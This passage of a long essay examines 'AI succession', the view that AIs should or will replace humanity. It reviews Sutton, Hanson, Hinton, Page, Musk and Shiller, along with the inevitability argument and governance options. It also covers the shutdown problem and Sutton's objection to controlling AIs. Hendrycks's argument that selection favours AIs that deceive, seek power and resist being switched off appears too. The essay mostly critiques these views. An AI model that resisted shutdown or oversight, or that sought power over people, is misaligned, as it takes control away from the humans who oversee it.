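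This standard doesn't require the player to be human, and swarming locusts would do badly by it. It needs the part about interesting things because bacteria have lasted more than three billion years and would otherwise be winning. An AI that wiped out everything around it might be behaving like a tumour.

Bach later discussed this idea with Faggella in *Joscha Bach*, an episode of The Trajectory's worthy successor series, but being a guest doesn't commit him to the host's opinions. In 2023 he predicted that humanity will end and offered a standard by which machines might be better than people, but that doesn't amount to saying that machines should take our place.

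### Geoffrey Hinton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas

Geoffrey Hinton often appears on lists of successionists because of one sentence. In May 2023, days after news broke that he had left Google, he told an MIT Technology Review conference it was quite conceivable that "humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later won a Nobel Prize, so his remark spread widely.

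He was describing a danger. He explained that digital minds could not have evolved by themselves, because somebody had to build the computers and power stations first. Once they exist, they can learn from everything people have written, and they might keep humans around for a while to run the power stations. Samuel Butler made a similar observation in 1863, but Butler thought the machines would continue to need us.

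Later the same month, Hinton signed a public statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In 2025 he proposed that developers try to give AI something like a mother's instincts, because a baby was the best example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Hinton makes a version of the prediction that AI will succeed humanity, but he rejects the view that it should, since someone who wanted humanity to be a passing phase would have no reason to look for ways to prolong it.

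Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who debated with Sutton in Toronto, is a less obvious case. Rifat reports that Agüera y Arcas agreed with many of Sutton's points and, like Sutton, tended to describe technology in ecological terms. But he disliked talk of dominance, which he considered a patriarchal way of looking at the world.

Agüera y Arcas developed an alternative in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), which presents AI as the latest in a long series of partnerships. The best-known example is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria that moved into a larger cell more than a billion years ago, and neither can now survive without the other. He thinks humans and their technology are joining in much the same way, into an intelligence larger than either.

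If Agüera y Arcas is right, nobody has to step aside. But the mitochondrion is a rather worrying model for whichever partner turns out to be smaller. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes, while most free-living bacteria need a thousand or more, and the cell controls how many mitochondria there are, so one partner can be in charge even in a partnership that lasts a billion years. Agüera y Arcas hopes that humans and AI will flourish together and hasn't called for machines to take the lead, so on this evidence he isn't a successionist.

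### Larry Page and Elon Musk

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and a computer scientist by training, comes up in these discussions more often than most of the scientists. He is said to have described digital minds as a natural and welcome continuation of the universe's evolution, and to have wanted people to let the best minds win. This would be a clear endorsement, but Page has not made the case publicly. It comes from other people's accounts of a private conversation with Elon Musk, chiefly the one in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Vox dates the quarrel to 2015, while a Wall Street Journal essay reproduced on Slashdot dates it to 2017, the year the book came out.

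Musk sided with humanity in that quarrel, and Page accused him of speciesism, or favouring humans just because they are human. But on 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the post terrifying.

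The bootloader comparison is less clear than Marcus assumed. A bootloader has nothing to do once the operating system is running, but it stays on the machine, and the computer needs it at the next restart. Musk seems to approve of superintelligence spreading through space, but he didn't say what would happen to the people who started it. He finances and runs AI companies but isn't an AI scientist.

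### How many clear endorsers are there?

The table gives each scientist's position on the three claims at the time of the statements described above.

| Who | When | Will it happen? | Would it be good? | Should people let it happen, or help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon | 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as fast as possible |
| Druggan | 2025 | Possibly | Yes, though he would prefer humans to survive | Yes, despite the risk |
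| Goertzel | 2010, 2012 | Yes, largely by merger | Yes | Yes, perhaps after a delay |
| Hanson | 2016, 2023 | Yes | Acceptable, like other descendants | Allow it, with some precautions |
| Bach | 2023 | Expects humanity to end, with or without AI | Unclear | Build agents that play long games |
| Hawkins | 2021 | No | Values knowledge above genes | Offers it as one option |
| Hinton | 2023, 2025 | Possibly | No | No |
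| Agüera y Arcas | 2023, 2025 | Expects a partnership | Hopes both will flourish | Work together |

Besides Sutton and Schmidhuber, only Verdon, Druggan and Goertzel clearly endorse succession. Hanson is a sixth if accepting succession counts as welcoming it. They don't all endorse the same thing, since Goertzel mostly has merger in mind and Schmidhuber expects the machines to leave.

A more thorough search would probably find a few more names, but other observers also describe the group as small. The Wall Street Journal essay called the view "a niche position in the AI world", though one with influential believers. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), the commentator David Shapiro, who used to hold the view, described its supporters as a "growing, but still small" chorus.

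## Would AIs replace us, merge with us or descend from us?

The people who welcome succession have different successors in mind. Druggan talked about passing the torch to another species, while Goertzel mostly expects people to become the new minds themselves. Sutton often talks about offspring. People who would be horrified by another species taking over may feel proud of their offspring, even if both descriptions refer to the same machines.

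Replacement means that humans die out or no longer matter, and separate AIs carry on. Merger means that people join with the machines and carry on in a new form. In the descendant framing, AIs are humanity's children, as in Moravec's "mind children".

| | Replacement | Merger | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do living people die? | Perhaps all of them | Not necessarily | Unclear |
| Does anyone's identity continue? | No | Yes, if the altered mind is still the same person | No, because a child is a new person |
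| Do human values carry over? | Only if the builders manage it | At first, though they may change later | Supposedly, through culture |
| Did people agree? | Not everyone | Those who merged may have | Unclear |

AIs could be our descendants whether they replaced us or merged with us. They could be our descendants even if they killed everyone, just as Oedipus was still Laius's son after killing him. So someone who calls AIs our children still has to explain what would happen to humans. Advocates of merger need a theory of identity on which people survive the procedure, such as Moravec's, and a plan for those who refuse it.

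### From augmented humans to AIs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used all three ideas in a 2017 blog post, which Torres (2026) quotes in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. He wrote that humans would be the first species to "design our own descendants", and that they could either start up digital intelligence and fade away or work out how to merge with it.

Sutton moved between these answers more quickly in his interview with Patel. He began by predicting succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans. Within five minutes he was describing his age of design, which leaves no obvious role for augmented humans. He then suggested people could regard these AIs as offspring. When Patel compared them to a future generation of humans, Sutton asked whether Patel meant that Homo sapiens might "give rise to a new group of people", as the Neanderthals had given rise to Homo sapiens.

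This produces a sequence from ordinary humans to augmented humans to AIs, in which each step looks small. A woman with an implant that improves her memory is still the same woman. If surgeons later replaced most of her brain, she would have a lot in common with an AI. But an AI that engineers trained from scratch was never a person, so it isn't a later version of someone like her, however similar their hardware. Sutton said "or", and which of the two it is matters a great deal to people alive now.

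The Neanderthals are also a poor example, because they were cousins of Homo sapiens, not ancestors. They died out about 40,000 years ago, after our ancestors spread into their territory. Most people outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA, so this was mostly replacement with a little merger.

### The case for kinship

Succession is most attractive when AIs are framed as our descendants, and some supporters of this framing mean it literally. Robin Hanson makes the fullest case in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He argues that evolved creatures are wary of powerful strangers who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks human behaviour has depended more on culture than on DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law so that they fit into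 a human world, and he expects those AIs to pass these tendencies on to the AIs they build. Hanson concludes that AIs are our descendants and that fighting them would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Hanson accepts some odd consequences in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* A person who kicks a pebble into other pebbles has technically produced descendants, though poor ones, because they share almost nothing with the kicker and soon stop. A novel counts too if it influences other novelists. Being a descendant therefore isn't enough to deserve support. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most, need the most support, and seem likely to spread widely and do the least harm to other descendants. An AI that killed human children would fail badly on harm, so even Hanson's theory gives people a reason to be choosy about which descendants they support.

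The comparison also draws on how people think about real families. Parents don't own their children, even though they made them and paid to raise them. Kinship is partly a choice too, since a couple who adopt a baby become her parents without being genetically related to her. Sutton appeals to both ideas when he objects to keeping AIs under control and says people can choose to see them as offspring.

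He objected to controlling AIs by asking Price whether parents would want an off button for a child who did the wrong thing. In the same answer, which Slashdot reproduces, he complained that people just assume they should be able to control AIs.

Nobody should want such a button for a child, because switching a child off means killing her. Switching off an AI can be more like giving it an anaesthetic, since engineers can save its state and restart it later. If AIs turn out to be conscious, permanently deleting one might well be as bad as Sutton implies. That would be a reason to use the button carefully, but people would still need some way to stop an AI that was doing serious harm, just as they use police and courts to stop grown-up children who do. Manila Bulletin's *Raise a child, not a god* (2025) says people should think of AIs as children, and it still recommends kill switches.

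Sutton's question also makes control sound easier than it is. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the difficulty of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Parents can physically overrule a toddler, but nobody knows how to guarantee that people could overrule an AI more capable than its makers.

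If AIs are like children, people mainly acquire duties towards them, and a parent's duties do not usually include dying to make room for their children. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) takes up an argument by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza that creators would owe AIs something like what parents owe children. It adds that creators should also ask whether existing would be in the AIs' interest. The answer could be a reason not to build them.

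Family analogies also differ in whether they suggest replacement. People expect children to outlive their parents, and *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have* warns that casting AI as the child makes displacement seem inevitable. Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts casts it as the mother instead, a role that doesn't usually involve replacing the child.

### Where the comparison breaks down

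Patel proposed teaching AIs to be honest, and pointed out that parents also try to shape their children's values. Sutton's best reply was that children "will still come up with different values that seem strange to their parents". This is true, and a fair answer to anyone who wants AIs to share today's values for ever. But whatever politics children adopt, evolution has already given them affection, pity and a dislike of pain. Engineers have to produce something similar on purpose, or hope that it emerges from training, so they have more reason than parents to worry about values.

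Patel also argued that kinship guarantees nothing. The Nazis were human, he said, and people would be very concerned about handing power to a future generation if they thought it would be Nazis. This seems right, and it applies even if AIs fully count as part of humanity. Sutton could have replied that people still have children even though some children might become Nazis. But other humans defeated the Nazis, and perhaps no one could defeat a much more capable AI. Patel also worried about how fast AIs would gain power and how little anyone understood them.

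Hanson complains that people think of AIs as an alien invasion. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines an actual alien invasion, with an advanced fleet coming to kill everyone and take the earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page would side with humanity. The reason to resist these aliens is that they plan to kill people, and that reason would be just as good if they were our offspring.

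Children also don't normally displace everyone alive. About 130 million babies are born each year into a world of more than eight billion people, and they take two decades to grow up. If AIs replaced humanity, a ten-year-old alive at the time would lose the rest of her life and any children she might have had, whereas her own children would normally take nothing like that from her. Torres lays out and rejects the argument that one generation replaces another every thirty years or so and nobody objects, so replacing humanity with AIs should be no different if they are fundamentally like humans.

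Hanson answers that AIs of human ability can't be rivals because they don't exist yet. He compares them to future space colonists, and thinks it would be a mistake to keep everyone on earth in case the colonists one day attacked. He grants that people might sensibly take sides once both groups existed. But AIs will share the earth with whoever is alive when they arrive, and someone who can foresee a conflict has little reason to wait until it starts before taking sides.

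A commenter on *Alignment and succession* suggests a much gentler kind of displacement. People might come to know an AI so compassionate and poetic that they preferred it to any children they could have, and let it continue as their descendant. If everyone freely made this choice, humanity would end without anyone dying early. This is probably the most appealing version of the descendant framing, but each person would be choosing only for their own line, so it wouldn't entitle a researcher to choose for other people's families.

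Another commenter on the same essay feels no more attached to humans ten thousand years from now than to AIs. When asked whether he would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and having a robot, he said that he didn't plan to have children, and that today's robots weren't generally better than babies anyway. *Why I am not a successionist* gives a reason to care more about distant humans than distant AIs. Its writer values every organism in the chain leading to those humans, and would perhaps accept descendants who had evolved inside a computer simulation if they began as faithful copies of his family. An AI that someone chose and loved might belong to such a chain, but one that a company built to write software probably wouldn't.

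### What would AIs inherit?

Critics also doubt that AIs inherit the right things. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson doesn't separate two lines of inheritance, DNA and memes (the ideas and habits people copy from one another). Machines would carry on the memes, while the human DNA line might end. Minding this isn't an evolutionary mistake, because the two lineages are competing. Hanson can reply that culture matters more than DNA, and many adoptive parents would agree. But evolution can't settle this for either side, since people don't have to value what it favours. Few, for example, would stop using contraception because evolution doesn't favour it.

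Even cultural inheritance requires more than exposure to human writing, because understanding a value doesn't mean holding it. A con man may understand trust better than his victims do. Language models learn from human text how people express kindness, and developers can train them to act kindly. This gives some support to the idea that AIs would be our descendants, but much less to the AI company researcher's claim, after the New York symposium, that the human spirit would live on.

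Sutton can't easily cite training on human text as evidence that AIs descend from us. He thinks language models are a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to The Tech, and wants his own agents to learn about the world from experience. He reminded Patel that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by learning from experience without human knowledge. The AIs Sutton expects to succeed us would therefore start with less human culture than today's chatbots.

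Sutton's agents could still pick up culture by living among people. He thinks babies learn mainly by trying things out, not by imitation, so he may see little difference between a child and one of his agents. But a baby is born with human feelings. Sutton also told Patel that language is "just a small veneer on the surface" of human intelligence, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding a human. He was talking about how minds work, not about what is worth preserving, but if most of what people are comes from being animals, an AI that inherited only their culture would lack most of what they are.

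### If merger comes first

If people merged with machines before AIs took over, the new minds would start out with human memories and attachments, and each person could decide whether to merge. *Humanity's Next Leap* describes merging with machines as one of the breakthroughs humanity will probably need to keep control of the world, so merging would be a way to avoid being replaced.

The transition might not be open to everyone, though. A biologist at the New York symposium told his companions that only a select group would make it, according to Vox, and Torres expects the technology's owners to keep most people out. Shapiro also describes how people could accept one implant or genetic change after another until they are no longer recognisably human, without anyone having voted for that result. He isn't convinced it will happen, because many people might prefer to use the same technology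 to become healthier and more beautiful humans.

Alexander doubts that merged humans would keep pace with AIs. He points out that people haven't merged with their guns, cars or laptops, even though surgeons could implant a gun in someone's arm. Pacemakers and cochlear implants are exceptions, but they mostly restore abilities that other people already have. A calculator inside the head would be little better than one in the hand, and anything more ambitious would mean rewiring the brain so much that it would be unclear whether the person was still the same.

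Alexander's main evidence is chess. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects a similar period in other kinds of work, when people and AIs together do better than AIs alone, and thinks it will end before anyone knows how to merge a brain with an AI.

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this kind of bottleneck. Suppose a share *b* of a person's thinking still has to go through the living brain, and a machine does the rest *s* times as fast as the brain would:

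overall speed-up = 1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*)

If a merged person's brain still does a tenth of the work, that person can never think more than ten times as fast as before, however fast the machine becomes. Minsky hoped for minds a million times faster than ours. A merged person could reach that speed only if the living brain did less than a millionth of the work, and by then it would be hard to tell merger from replacement. Uploading would remove this limit, but uploaded people would still have minds that evolved for a very different life, and they would compete with minds that engineers had designed for the work.

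But life, unlike chess, has no fixed goal, so a person might contribute nothing to an AI's skill and still decide what it is for. Merged humans also need to keep pace with AIs only if slower minds lose out. Human chess has thrived since computers became unbeatable, largely because tournaments ban them. Similar rules could let ordinary people keep their place, if the AIs obeyed the rules or somebody was strong enough to enforce them.

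## Is AI succession inevitable?

Richard Sutton doubts that anybody could be strong enough to enforce such rules on the whole world. He started from this point when he gave Patel his four-part argument for inevitability in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people have no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
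3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that the world will pass to AIs or to humans augmented by AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces a line of writers, from Vernor Vinge to the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, who extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power indefinitely. Sutton's argument is better than many earlier ones because it doesn't depend on any trend continuing, though all four of its steps must be true.

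### Can anyone hold AI back without a world government?

Sutton's first step is true, since nobody governs the world. But his conclusion follows only if AI development can't be stopped without a world government, and countries have often held back from powerful technologies without one.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they forget the weapons that states planned but never built.

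People have also held back from some technologies without a treaty. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could stop global warming for $1–10 billion a year, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), and by mid-century the benefits could be about a thousand times the cost. No large country does it, because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small, and most climate scientists oppose the research. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a human either, thirty years after Dolly the sheep was born.

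In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restrict their own experiments on combining DNA from different organisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this as evidence that researchers may accept prohibitions when they aren't sure they can contain a new danger.

Other cases are less encouraging. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite a broad consensus against doing so. Treaties have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody prevented their invention. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the physicist Leo Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at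 best in keeping the relevant research secret. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, failed.

AI is probably harder to restrain than most of these technologies. Maas points out that restraint came more easily when a technology had no profitable intermediate stages, or when a single institution owned it. Many companies build AI, and they can sell each version. The first country to build superintelligence might also gain a great deal over its rivals, while a country that cloned people would gain little.

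But it would gain this only if it could control the machine. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If every government expects the winner of a race to lose control of its superintelligence, each has a reason to prefer that nobody builds one.

In 2026 both companies and governments took small steps. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project replied in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone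 dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Their estimate is good evidence for Sutton, because it suggests that one company achieves little by pausing alone.

An agreement between the United States and China would matter far more. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither statement sets any limit, but the two governments could agree on one without agreeing on how the world should be governed.

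They would also have a practical way to enforce it, at least for now. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a plan in which states ban training above a certain amount of computing power, move AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track every new chip. This is feasible because a handful of factories make almost all the most powerful AI chips.

The plan gets harder as AI research advances. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years and two in ten, and no inspector could hope to find two chips. Barnett therefore wants to restrict research into such methods as well. He also wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because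 a few chips could run it and its owners could never prove that they had deleted every copy.

Governments can probably still restrain AI, but they may lose the ability if they wait. Even a good agreement might not last. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. This is the strongest point in Sutton's favour, since he sets no deadline for succession and a ban would have to hold every year to prevent it.

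### Will researchers understand intelligence and go beyond the human level?

AI succession doesn't depend on researchers working out how intelligence works, though they may well do so. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it, and companies have built very capable language models without knowing in any detail how they work. If AIs took over before anyone understood them, Sutton's prediction would come true, but this would hardly be the "age of design" that he wants people to be proud of.

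There is strong evidence that AI can surpass the human level. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and in November 2026 AI helped prove it. The next month, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

These systems' abilities are still uneven. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). An AI that can prove a famous theorem but needs human help with most code changes isn't superintelligent in the full sense.

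This unevenness makes it harder to stop at the human level, because AI never reaches that level in everything at once. A company stopping there would have to give up superhuman mathematics before its robots could do laundry. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human proposes strict global limits that would keep AI's general ability at roughly the human level but let companies build powerful specialised tools. He calls the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". His limits would need much the same international cooperation as Barnett's, so whether researchers stop depends largely on whether governments can agree.

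### Do the most intelligent beings gain power?

Sutton's fourth step, that the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power over time, is untrue among humans. Henry VI inherited the English throne in 1422, before his first birthday. Every adult at court was more intelligent than he was, but the nobles governed in his name and let him take over when he grew up. Similarly, the physicists who designed the atomic bomb didn't get to decide where to drop it.

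Sutton's argument is stronger if he is comparing species. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock account for more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. People are weaker than gorillas and slower than horses, so this dominance is hard to explain except by intelligence. But Boudry and Friederich attribute it mostly to collective intelligence, meaning what people can do once they share knowledge and organise themselves, so institutions are part of the explanation even in this comparison.

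Humans would start out more like Henry than like the gorillas, because they own the data centres and have the law and the army on their side. But Henry kept his throne as a baby because enough capable adults were willing to defend his claim. If AIs come to run the banks, the police and the weapons, human owners will likewise depend on the AIs' willingness to respect their property. Whether intelligence brings power would then depend on alignment, which Sutton doesn't mention in any of his four steps.

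AIs could also manage most of the world's resources without succeeding us, much as a fund manager invests billions of pounds for pensioners who can replace her.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) notes that the strongest male dominates in many animal species, but human groups band together against would-be tyrants, and weapons let a small person defeat a large one. He suggests that people and AIs could form a similar coalition against any AI that tried to seize control. He admits this would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs in the coalition turned against people.

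### What do four likely steps add up to?

Suppose each of Sutton's steps, read strongly enough to support the next, has an 80% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four are true is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

An argument with four quite likely steps is more likely than not to fail at one or more of them. To be 95% sure of all four, Sutton would need to be nearly 99% sure of each.

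But the steps probably aren't independent. If countries are racing one another, they are less likely to agree on limits, more likely to pay for research into superintelligence and more likely to put it in charge of things. Say there is a 75% chance of such a race, in which each step has a 95% chance of being true, and a 25% chance of cooperation, in which each has a 35% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all four rises to 61%:

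(0.75 × 0.95<sup>4</sup>) + (0.25 × 0.35<sup>4</sup>) ≈ 0.61

| How the steps are related | Chance that all four are true |
|---|---|
| At most one can fail | 20% |
| Independent | 41% |
| A race makes all of them likelier | 61% |
| They stand or fall together | 80% |

The figure could also fall below 41%, because success at one step might cause failure at another. For example, an AI clearly about to surpass people might frighten governments into cooperating, as Hendrycks hopes.

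These percentages give only the chance that all four of Sutton's steps hold, and succession could happen even if they don't. Researchers might build superintelligence without ever understanding intelligence, or a world government might choose to hand over power. If the four steps have a 41% chance of holding, and succession has a 30% chance of happening some other way when they don't, the total probability of succession is about 59%.

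Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also make an event seem too unlikely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reached its estimate this way, and one of its steps was that humans wouldn't deliberately slow AI down. That estimate already looks far too low. A forecaster who breaks an event into enough steps, and is a bit too doubtful about each, can make almost any event seem impossible. Multiplying is still a fair test of the word "inevitable", because an outcome isn't inevitable if it depends on a step that is only 80% likely.

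### Dan Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

Hendrycks reaches a similar prediction with a different argument. He uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AIs can meet all three because they will differ from one another, developers will reuse old designs and data, and companies will copy the AIs that work best.

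If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI only not to get caught, the rival's AI has more options. It will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects this kind of competition to favour AIs that deceive people, gather power and make themselves hard to switch off. He calls such AIs selfish, but they needn't intend any harm, just as a lion that kills another male's cubs doesn't intend to spread its genes.

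Hendrycks thinks humans will lose control by default, but he wants people to resist. He finds the views of Sutton, Schmidhuber and other thinkers "deeply alarming", and says many of them seem to confuse evolution with progress. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar that now makes them ill, and a tendency to distrust strangers. Evolution might be just as bad for the AIs, which could end up in endless arms races with one another. A successionist who cares about the welfare of AIs therefore also has a reason to want people to intervene.

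Hendrycks recommends more safety research, no rights for AIs for several decades, and cooperation between companies and countries to remove the pressure to compete. These recommendations are consistent with his prediction, which is about what happens if people don't coordinate.

Boudry and Friederich think that even this prediction is too strong. They accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by choosing which ones reproduce. People similarly choose which AIs to develop and release. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and began copying themselves without supervision. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AIs submissive and eager to please, the opposite of selfish.

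Hendrycks points out, however, that an AI can spread just by appearing useful. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeders can also want the wrong things, citing fighting dogs and military AI. An army that fears defeat might knowingly choose a dangerous system.

Another reason to expect AIs to seek power, besides natural selection, is that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a machine that stays switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry objects in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

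Hendrycks and his critics both think a great deal depends on whether people keep control over which AIs get copied, and neither side thinks the answer is already settled.

### What would follow if succession were inevitable?

Inevitability alone doesn't support Sutton's advice to embrace AI, just as the certainty of death isn't a reason to welcome it. Nor does inevitability make preparation pointless. Another major earthquake will almost certainly hit San Francisco someday, and engineers still strengthen the bridges.

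People could also influence what kind of succession happens, since Sutton's four steps allow for anything from benevolent augmented humans to machines that have killed everybody. Even someone certain of succession has good reason to work for a better version of it.

Timing also matters, because if succession came in 200 years instead of 20, nearly everyone alive today could live out their life first, and researchers would have far longer to work on alignment. Hendrycks argues that even people who care mainly about filling the universe with intelligence should be patient. He estimates that each year of delay might lose them a few galaxies, while rushing could ruin the whole future. Delay could also do more immediate harm, since about 60 million people die every year and superintelligence might save many of them. That is a serious reason to want AI soon, so that it can cure people, but it doesn't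 justify replacing them.

The belief that succession is inevitable can also help make it happen. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) describes a US Senate hearing at which Richard Blumenthal considered a pause in AI development. As a senator, he is one of the few people who could write rules for the industry, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush without rules.

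Maas gives an example of the same thing in reverse. For centuries nobody in England built mechanised sawmills, because people widely but wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

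## Would a future of AIs be as valuable as a human one?

If people can still influence or prevent succession, they need some idea of whether it would be an improvement. The moral case for succession starts from a belief most people hold, that a mind matters because of what it experiences or achieves, not what it is made of. If surgeons replaced damaged parts of a woman's brain with electronics, and she still loved her family and felt pain, few people would think her pain had stopped mattering. By the same reasoning, an AI that could suffer as she does would deserve as much sympathy.

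AIs might have far more to gain from life than humans do. They could live for thousands of years, feel deeper joy and understand things that no human will. A galaxy of such minds would contain more of everything that makes human life worth having. Anyone who preferred a human future would seem guilty of speciesism, a word the British psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 to compare people's treatment of animals with racism.

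### Larry Page's quarrel with Elon Musk

Larry Page made the charge of speciesism famous by directing it at Elon Musk. In April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that Page predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia, and called him a "specieist" for worrying about the risks (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk recalled asking what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and said Page answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived.

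Only Musk has reported that answer. The story helped him in court, where he was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft and said that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. He had also told the story many times before, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* repeats a milder version from Max Tegmark's book, in which Page argues that people should let digital minds be free and not try to stop or enslave them. Page could believe that without accepting human extinction.

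By one account Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." He didn't need to concede so much. Someone who objects to AIs killing everybody isn't giving humans extra weight, and could object just as strongly if humans planned to kill every conscious AI.

### Derek Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller made a much more careful case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. He also assumes it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.

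Shiller then needs a principle about future generations, which he draws from cases like climate change. Suppose a government keeps burning coal, and people in 2200 suffer for it. The policy also affects which couples meet and when they have children, so different people are alive in 2200 than would have been otherwise. None of them can complain that the coal made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Most people still think the government acted wrongly. Shiller infers that it is wrong to bring about a worse-off population for a small gain to ourselves. He sees no good way to accept this while denying that we should make a small sacrifice to bring about a better-off one.

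Shiller argues that land, energy and materials are limited, and that artificial creatures could use them to live much better lives than humans do. Once that is possible, he thinks, replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, people would have fewer children or none, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He also allows that people may have a right to have natural children.

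Shiller's argument is hard to dismiss because it requires only that it is better for whoever lives on the earth to live well, not that a larger population is better. He also has reasonable answers to some obvious objections. If struggle gives life depth, designers could build in the right amount, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly that amount. Even if medicine could perfect humans instead of replacing them, they would still need a lot of farmland.

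Shiller answers the objection about diversity by suggesting that a "token number" of humans could remain in small communities. This concedes more than he seems to realise, because what counts as a token number depends on how much there is to share. Shiller was thinking of the earth's resources but, as Schmidhuber points out, space has far more. Eight billion people who stayed on earth would be using a token share of the solar system's resources. Shiller's argument would then support creating happy AIs, but it would give people a reason to die out only while they and the AIs had to share one planet.

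The argument also has no natural stopping point. Shiller considers it about as plausible that people should replace all animal life too. If the artificial creatures learned to design happier successors, they would have to let those successors replace them.

### What would make a successor worthy?

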